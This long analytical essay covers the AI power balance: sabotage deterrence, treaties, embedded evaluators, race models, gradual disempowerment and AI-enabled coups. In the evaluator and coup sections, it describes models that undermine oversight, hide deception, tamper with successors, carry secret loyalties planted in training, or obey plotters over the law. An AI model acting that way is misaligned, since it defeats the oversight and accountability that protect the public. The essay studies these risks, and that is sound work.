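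Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. A state that misses the warning signs may lose the race without knowing it was close, and one that mistakes an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance may attack for no reason. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose 2% of a rival's large AI projects are bids for dominance, and a spy agency recognises 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

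Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose to reduce the danger through gradual escalation, talks about what each side would tolerate and, eventually, inspections. Their reply is a fair answer to anyone who thinks states would otherwise leave each other alone, but it doesn't show that the remaining danger would be small.

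Hendrycks and Khoja also disagree with David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about speed. Abecassis thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, which would leave no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. If a recursion turns out to be too fast, they would have states agree on an earlier warning sign, but states would then have to threaten projects that look much more like ordinary AI research.

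### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

Researchers at the think tank RAND raised a different objection. A state that gives in to the threat of sabotage has to stop its project, and one that ignores the threat loses its project to sabotage. Since the two outcomes are about equally bad for the state, it may as well try to continue the project.

Suppose a state values winning at 100 and gives up 5 to make the attempt. If sabotage only ends the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time. If rivals also impose a penalty of 90 when the project fails, a success rate just above 50% is enough to deter the state. The threat of sabotage therefore works much better if rivals can impose further losses, but to do so they must be strong in other ways and willing to risk a wider conflict.

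Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even when it doesn't prevent the attempt. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money protecting its project, which slows it down, and it reveals its intentions by refusing all talks. These effects give rivals more time, though they are weaker than deterrence.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in their post *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that MAIM could work as nuclear deterrence has. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two objected that retaliation would be unreliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. That is true of the physical damage, but they also want early sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line, and a state that takes the damage for an accident or blames the wrong country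 won't understand the warning.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would carry out the threat at all. It predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. According to the paper, this could change if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A state might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. MAIM may therefore be least credible early on, when limited sabotage would be enough, and most credible when a crisis is already very dangerous.

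A growing capability gap would probably rule out cyberattacks and other sabotage first, because the leader could use its AI to secure its networks and find spies. The rival's missiles would still work. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missiles and would be dangerously unstable. They favour deterrence over racing, but expect it to slow AI progress, not stop it permanently.

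A leader could also try to make sabotage unnecessary. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading state could convince others that it wouldn't exploit its lead. For example, it could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, or use hardware to prevent AI from having certain capabilities. Like any rising power, the state would have a commitment problem, so its promises would reassure rivals only if breaking them would harm it or be physically difficult.

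### Treaties need access more than equal capability

States could also agree to limits on AI development and check that everyone respects them. Hendrycks and Khoja mention two methods from *Superintelligence Strategy*: verifying where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI.

An inspector can count chips or check that they are where they should be without understanding the models that run on them. A country with no frontier AI could do this about as well as the leading country, provided its inspectors could get into the building. This part of a treaty therefore depends more on access than on parity. An inspector would need more capability to judge what a training run was for, or whether a new algorithm had made the agreed limit on chips meaningless. AI might help with such judgements, but AI Frontiers points out that the tools may not exist until progress has already passed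 critical thresholds.

Parity matters more for getting states to sign a treaty and for enforcing it than for the inspections themselves. A state with a comfortable lead has little to gain from signing, unless it fears sabotage or losing control of its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think states won't rush to adopt inspections without a strong reason, and they expect deterrence to provide one. Once a treaty is in force, someone also has to be able to stop a state that breaks it, since an inspector may discover a secret project and be unable to do anything about it.

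Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to impose penalties on treaty violators that exceed what the violators gain. This resembles the added penalty of 90 in the example above. But a state that broke the treaty successfully might be too strong to punish. Manheim answers that the superintelligence itself will take part in such disputes, and that the agreement would specify how it should remedy the violation. For this to help, the AI would have to care more about the agreement than about the wishes of the state that built it.

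### Defending ourselves with AI

Sabotage and treaties are meant to stop a dangerous project, while Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers how people could protect themselves once powerful AI is in use. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software developers already need it to find and fix security flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud quickly, and armies may need it against other countries' armies.

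This defence could fail even without a front-runner if the defending and attacking systems colluded. Cotra thinks the situation would be precarious even if misalignment weren't a problem. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, so ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. If AI sped up research enough, a lead of a few months could mean a vast difference in capability. If Claude were ahead, for example, all other AI systems might be useless against it, and people might have to rely on Claude itself for protection.

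The relevant parity is between the leading company's AI and the best AI that its potential victims can get from someone else. Ordinary people don't have to be as capable as either. As the gap widens, other suppliers stop being an adequate alternative. A government can then defend itself only with a system that the company controls, and that system might obey the company's chief executive instead of the normal chain of command. A company could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop its own weapons.

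Governments already have a mild version of this problem. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal describes how the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Segal concludes that the United States has no stable balance of power between AI companies and the state. The episode shows that a government can still punish a company whose AI it is using. The Pentagon could probably risk this partly because other companies had models about as good.

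One way to keep that option open would be to make sure several companies always have equally capable AI. Cotra thinks this would be difficult to engineer and would make the race more dangerous, and suggests two other remedies.

The first would require companies to sell any model that they use internally. A government could then defend itself with AI as good as the company's own, even if no other developer had a comparable model. But the customers' AI would not be independent of the company's, because their copies would share any hidden loyalty to the developer.

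Companies might also have ways around such a rule. A developer could price the model too high for most customers, or sell it with restrictions that it removed for its own staff. It could also keep most of its computing power for itself and run a million copies while its largest customer ran ten thousand. A rule on sales would therefore need to cover how much customers could use the model and which of its abilities they could access. To be safe, it would also need to allow some restrictions, since a model that can find flaws in important software can also help criminals exploit them.

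Cotra's other remedy would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. This doesn't depend on AIs being comparably capable, because a law-abiding AI could refuse to help its developer seize power even if it were far ahead of every other system. But the remedy works only if the training succeeds and the law forbids the dangerous act. It also doesn't address what happens if the people who control the government change the law.

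One reader of Cotra's post thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies. Nationalisation would remove the threat of a company overpowering the state, but concentrate the same capability in the executive branch. Another reader suggested preventing AI from matching human researchers, so that no company could pull ahead so quickly.

### Inspectors inside the companies

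Both of Cotra's remedies need a third party to verify that companies comply. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why inspectors would need so much access. Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then a misaligned model may already have caused harm inside the company or tampered with its successor. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says these late tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors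 cover every use of a model.

Anthropic began its independent evaluator programme in October with six people from METR. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The six have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

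OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

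| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal systems and information, with employee-like access | Its own conclusions, and whether they depend on anything Anthropic redacted |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | For four months, whether models try to undermine oversight in training, tests and internal use | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
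| Transluce, at OpenAI | For six weeks, how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Independent findings about those tests |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in.

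OpenAI presents the pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several companies signed in September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes those commitments as voluntary. Anthropic, which also signed, says the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until 31 December to hire auditors, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The deadline will extend outside checks to companies that have so far allowed few, but the auditors' usefulness will depend on access terms like those in the table.

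### Do inspectors need equally capable AI?

Much of an inspector's work needs no AI. A person can find out whether a monitor covers every internal use of a model, whether staff followed the company's rules, and what happened after someone reported a problem. A far more capable model wouldn't make these questions much harder to answer, as long as the records were accurate.

Other questions do require strong AI, such as whether a model tries to undermine its overseers. Inspectors may have to search millions of pages of the model's reasoning and judge whether it is hiding something. They would probably use the company's own models for this, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. Those models are capable enough but not independent, and if the company were far ahead of its rivals, inspectors would have no equally capable alternative.

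Redactions have already limited what the public can learn from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where checking it would be most useful. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it were uncertain.

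Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, before the programme began, that it would not provide a real check. Gyges thought METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

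The most serious objection is that inspectors lack authority over the company. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. METR can publish a warning, or say that the company has blocked it, but someone else has to act. Inspection can therefore work even if the inspectors are much weaker than the company, provided that a government, customers or investors are strong enough to make the company respond. Otherwise, the company might let inspectors see everything and ignore their findings.

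### How rivalry can make a disaster more likely

Rivals may push the front-runner to take risks as well as restrain it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

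Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.3. It would then have almost a 30% chance of success, which it prefers to the leader's winning. The leader foresees this and cuts its own safety to 0.2, because the second team could then catch up only by giving up all precautions. The general result is that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1:

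| Leader's lead | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In this model, parity is the most dangerous situation of all. A leader with a large enough lead can afford every precaution.

The paper then draws each team's capability at random between 0 and *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than taking risks. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1:

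| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity increases the danger. More teams usually do too, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

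In the model, the teams are safest when none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. This conflicts with MAIM and with treaties, which both depend on states seeing one another's progress. The conflict arises because teams in the model can only decide how much risk to take, whereas parties to a treaty can also show that they have stopped.

The model also leaves out the reasons to want rivals. Nobody in it can sabotage a dangerous project, expose a flaw or offer a safer product. Only accidents count as disasters, so a careful team that used its AI to rule everyone else would count as a success, although the losers' payoffs can reflect their dislike of that result. The model is good evidence that rivalry does harm, but it can't show whether that harm outweighs the benefit of having someone who can resist the winner.

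*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) updates the model for two states that choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and develop AI with maximum safety. The harm from a catastrophe can outweigh the benefit of winning. If both states fear catastrophe enough, pausing is in each one's interest even when the other races. If they fear it less, the result depends on how close the two states are.

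Suppose a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to each state.

- Two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if both pause or both race. A state that races alone wins 80% of the time, so racing brings it 0.56 instead of 0.50. Racing is also better if the other races. Both therefore race, and the risk of catastrophe is 15%.
- Now suppose one state is far ahead and would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, or 70% if it paused while the other raced. It does slightly better by pausing, with 0.655 instead of 0.615. The state behind still prefers to race, which brings it 0.21 instead of 0.10. The risk of catastrophe falls to 4.5%.

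A large lead can make the leader more careful, but the trailing state may still gamble, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". This suggests that even if the leader is responsible, someone has to restrain the trailing state, by sabotage, by agreement or by convincing it that losing would be bearable. Roussel and colleagues find that reducing the winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

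Cotra similarly argues that a tighter race leaves companies less slack for work on alignment and control. A company six months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first, but a company two weeks ahead can't.

This complicates Cotra's own proposal to make companies sell their internal models. Customers could defend themselves better, but rival developers could also use the leader's best AI for their research, which might narrow the gap and leave the leader less time for safety. A rule could bar rivals from doing this, but it would have to distinguish AI research from the ordinary programming that many customers would want the model for.

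Rivalry also limits what inspectors can report. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If regulators received the full evidence in confidence, they could check METR's conclusions and use their powers to act, though the public would still see only part of the evidence.

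## Do political checks survive when people are no longer needed?

Someone must also restrain a government that is strong enough to restrain an AI company. In a democracy, voters, courts and the press do this. Even dictators listen to the people they rule to some extent, because they need them to work, pay taxes, staff the government and fight. A ruler who could get all of this from AI would have less reason to listen.

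*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a state roughly in line with their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting. The other is the state's reliance on their labour and cooperation, which may matter even more but is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without it.

People have this leverage as long as they are hard to replace, even if they are less capable than AI. Whether they have it therefore depends on how they compare with the best substitute their ruler can get.

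### What workers, officials and soldiers can refuse

Workers and taxpayers provide most of a typical state's income. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive to their people because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues think this helps explain why South Korea and Taiwan became democracies. Their autocratic governments had to invest in public education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations.

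Suppose a government raises 100 a year, 80 of it from people's work. A crackdown that makes people a quarter less productive costs it 20. Now suppose AI companies grow until the government raises 300 a year, only 10 of it from people's work. The same crackdown now costs it 2.5, less than 1% of its income, and a strike would put less pressure on the government for the same reason.

Human officials decide how to apply the law in each case, and they can delay an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out. AI officials wouldn't build up their own power bases, take bribes or object on principle. Rulers may find all of this attractive, but the lack of principled objections would remove a check on their power.

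Soldiers and police restrain a government because it can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits them from, and because individuals may refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints. AI surveillance might also let the police find the organisers of a protest before it starts.

Officials will probably lose their leverage first, since replacing desk work takes only software. Replacing soldiers also takes drones or robots. But the danger can become serious before an army is fully automated, because a coup requires far fewer soldiers than an economy requires workers.

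Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Slave owners depended on their slaves and still mistreated them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. The governments of those countries need workers and soldiers too. The Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, even though the country ran almost entirely on human labour, and lost power when Vietnam invaded.

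The leverage argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about limits. A state that needs people can't kill or starve too many of them without weakening itself, and a weakened state may fall to its neighbours or its own army. People get more than this basic protection only if they can organise and withhold their work.

### Seizing power with loyal AI

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use AI to take over a state. Large undertakings have always needed many people who were at least fairly willing to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A coup needs fewer, but any of them might refuse or give the plan away.

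Suppose a coup needs twenty commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The coup then succeeds 12% of the time. If AI systems that always obey the plotters replace fifteen of the commanders, it succeeds 59% of the time.

80,000 Hours describes three ways in which plotters could get such obedience:

- A military might train its AI to obey a head of state or another official instead of the law.
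- Someone with access to a developer's training process might give its models a secret loyalty, and those models might pass it on to their successors.
- Attackers with a large advantage in hacking might take over many military systems at once, or disable the ones that would resist.

Detecting secret loyalties depends most on parity between AI systems. Auditors might find one if their own AI were about as good as the developer's, but a company far ahead of everyone else could probably hide it.

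AI could also make coups harder. Suppose one model runs the fifteen automated commands, and its developer has trained it to follow the law, so it refuses an illegal order 90% of the time. The coup then succeeds only about 6% of the time, half as often as with twenty human commanders. But all fifteen commands now depend on the same training. Anyone who secretly changes the model gains control of all of them at once, whereas a plotter would have to persuade fifteen human commanders separately.

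Mature democracies almost never have coups. But 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes carried out a successful coup with no technological advantage, by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. A partly automated army might therefore be enough for a coup if the human units hesitated.

### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could happen without anyone intending it. A country that keeps people in charge of its defence, economy or regulation may fall behind one that hands more of this work to AI, so each government has a reason to automate. The results may look good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The boards that oversee these systems need more AI to understand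 them.

The economy, culture and the state can influence one another in harmful ways, so we can't assume that they would correct one another. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same.

Redistribution has a similar weakness. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can live well without working. But the government would no longer depend on their taxes, and they would depend on its payments, which shifts leverage from citizens to the state. A basic income would solve poverty but make it more important that the state stays accountable.

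*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including this one. It notes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is questionable, because people will still have leverage for much of the process and could use it to slow things down. They would have to notice in time, though, and a booming economy could hide what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

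The two accounts imply different remedies. A law-abiding AI would refuse to help with a coup, but it would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which every step may be legal. A coup would also leave a few people in charge, while a gradual loss of influence might leave nobody in charge.

Hadshar's analysis for 80,000 Hours combines the two. It covers deliberate power grabs, economic forces that make some groups rich enough to bypass institutions, and damage to people's ability to understand events and organise. One of these alone might not be enough, but each makes the others easier.

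In Hadshar's fictional scenario, a company called Apex holds three of the nine seats on a council that controls American AI development. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict that if the merger is blocked, China will overtake the United States and the economy will collapse. The proposal fails without anyone breaking up a crowd or cancelling an election. When voters ask their AI advisers about the merger, the advisers say it serves the national interest.

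### Could elections, courts and property survive anyway?

Institutions may outlast the conditions that produced them. Most pensioners no longer work or fight, for example, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are often afraid to cut their pensions. So people can keep political power without economic leverage. But workers have reason to support pensioners, who are their parents, and they expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, there would be no workers with economic leverage to support pensioners.

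Rich democracies have also been very durable. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, although Turkey may since have become an exception. If AI makes countries richer, that should help their democracies last. But every one of the democracies in that record needed its workers, so we can't tell from it whether wealth or workers' leverage kept them stable.

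An election restrains a leader only if losing it forces the leader out of office. Leaders who lose usually do leave, partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying them if they stayed. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others." By that definition, a vote gives people power only when it can make a ruler do something the ruler doesn't want to do.

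Elections could also continue while deciding very little. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America where the candidate who promises the most generous material benefits wins, and voters accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people read and believe.

*AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984* and a more hopeful one, in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' own earlier statements. Today this takes time and expertise that few voters have. Easier checking could make elections a better guide to what people want, as long as the agents don't favour the companies that built them. Easier checking wouldn't help much against a leader who could ignore the election result.

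Courts have the same difficulty because judges depend on others to carry out their rulings. If AI comes to write and interpret most laws, people may also need AI to find out what their rights are.

Property is the other possible source of leverage. People who own shares in AI companies would have an income and some influence even if full automation made their labour worthless. But ownership is very unequal. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner from 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The company's founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held stakes worth $433 billion, while the poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion.

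That works out to about $82 million per person at Anthropic and $9,600 per family. The exact figures matter little, since share prices can fall and debts lower the net worth of poor households, but existing ownership would clearly give most people very little influence. Giving everyone a substantial share would help, but a government would have to do it while voters could still insist on it, and then keep enforcing everyone's property rights.

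### What oil states can show

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already depend much less on their citizens' taxes because they have other income, such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as a partial precedent. Rentier governments can act more independently of the population, since people who pay no tax take less part in politics and the state can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal.

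But resource wealth doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Many oil-rich autocracies were already autocracies before they had oil, so oil can't fully explain why they are autocratic. This suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of one source of leverage, and that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a lot.

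Norway's example offers only limited reassurance about AI. Oil pays for much of what its government does, but Norwegians still run the government's offices, staff the army and do most of the country's work. Advanced AI could replace people in all of these roles, perhaps quickly, and no state has gone through that.

### Giving each branch of government strong AI

Hadshar's interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi includes a proposal to give several branches of government access to the best AI systems. 80,000 Hours also mentions auditors, and recommends sharing the best systems more widely when this is safe. Wider access is meant to restore a balance of capabilities because, according to the analysis, today's checks and balances were designed for a world that runs on human labour and where capabilities are much more even.

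Suppose a president's AI drafts a 4,000-page emergency law overnight. A legislature with no comparable system can't read it before the vote. With one, the legislature might find a clause that lets the president postpone elections. For this check to work, the branches' AI systems have to be comparably capable, but the legislators don't have to match them.

The systems also have to be independent. If both branches use the same model, and that model is secretly loyal to the president, the legislature's copy won't mention the clause. Using models from two developers would reduce this risk, as long as both were good enough.

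A legislature that finds the clause can refuse to pass the law, but the refusal may have no effect if the president controls an automated army. A more complete version of the proposal would require several branches of government to authorise any major use of military AI, so that no single person could command it.

Cotra warns that a company far enough ahead in AI might overpower a state. Closer government oversight makes that harder, but 80,000 Hours points out that it could also help officials seize power themselves. Very few people have tried any of these measures, so there is little evidence about which would work.

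### A forecast of extreme concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter in November, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

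The number applies only if both conditions hold. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of that would count it as an overall risk of about 12%, then add the risk of extreme concentration in other circumstances. As 80,000 Hours notes, would-be dictators may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them, but the second condition, solved alignment, would remove that fear.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

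- an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI
- a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company

Routes in which an AI company's leader acts without a head of government add up to only about 8%. According to nonplus, this is mainly because the company's own government could notice its growing power and step in. The estimate therefore assumes the state stays strong enough to restrain the company. An alliance between the two is more dangerous because the state, the most important check on the company, becomes its partner.

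nonplus says the forecast's wide ranges mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can expose inconsistencies, but it doesn't provide evidence about events that have never happened. The figure is more useful for comparing the routes than for measuring the risk.

The forecast also doesn't measure the chance that ordinary people lose their political leverage. A ruling party of 10,000 that could govern without needing anyone else wouldn't count, because more than 25 people would share control. A world in which institutions gradually stopped serving human interests, with nobody in charge, wouldn't count either. The chance that most people lose their say could therefore be well above 23%, even if the forecast is right.

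## How concentrated is AI capability now?

The risk that a few people end up with most of the power depends partly on how evenly AI capability is spread today. As of late 2026, several companies sell models of nearly equal quality. Computing power is more concentrated, since five companies own most of it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers. Outsiders know little about how good the companies' unreleased models are. These four measures describe balances of power between different groups, so a single figure for concentration would be misleading.

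### The race between public models

The research group Epoch AI merges results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had earlier found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a lead of 5 points is worth

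5 / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

But OpenAI caught up within days. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly matched Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these two as the top models on the index. The 4.3 months are Fable 5.2's lead over the best model OpenAI had released by then. OpenAI evidently had a better one almost ready, so Anthropic's lead as a company was much shorter.

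How many months a gap in points represents also depends on how fast models are improving. In June, according to ProPakistani, Claude Fable 5 led the index with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Over the next five months, the top score rose 13 points, or about 31 points a year. At that pace, a 5-point gap equals only about two months of progress. Epoch AI changed its scoring method during that period, but this moved scores by only about a point on average.

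The new method also estimates the probability that one model is really more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The order of models with similar scores is therefore quite uncertain.

Another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), consists of nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts Google third in mid-November, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) gives Anthropic's score, and OpenAI's can be calculated from the 5-point gain reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

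| Company | Best public model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |

The top-ranked model changes quickly. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Google's best model had 50. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first with 59, and Fable 5.2 overtook it less than two weeks later. Google had seemed to be losing its place among the leading developers until it released Gemini 4 Argon in September. That model scored 23 points more than Google's previous large model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

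The leader also depends on the test. In October, six models from five companies, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, each came first on at least one of the nine tests. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Google's models held the top three places in mid-November and Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). But Google's best model was only 24 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which by the Elo formula means voters would prefer the Google model's answer about 53% of the time.

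All this is good evidence that at least three companies have roughly equal public models, which bears mainly on the balance between companies. Cotra feared that a government might one day have no alternative to the leading company's AI, but for now a government could replace Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google. Close scores also mean that AIs from different developers are capable enough to check one another, though a checker with the same blind spots would still help little.

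### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed relative to that of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Google and Meta own a great deal, but they use much of it for other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show, and Google also rents chips to customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025:

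| Lab | Best estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The best estimates for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide if new chips take three months to go into service, which would make the five labs' share 38%. If chips take six months, only about 12 million were running, and the share would be 51%. Epoch AI thinks the share was probably under half.

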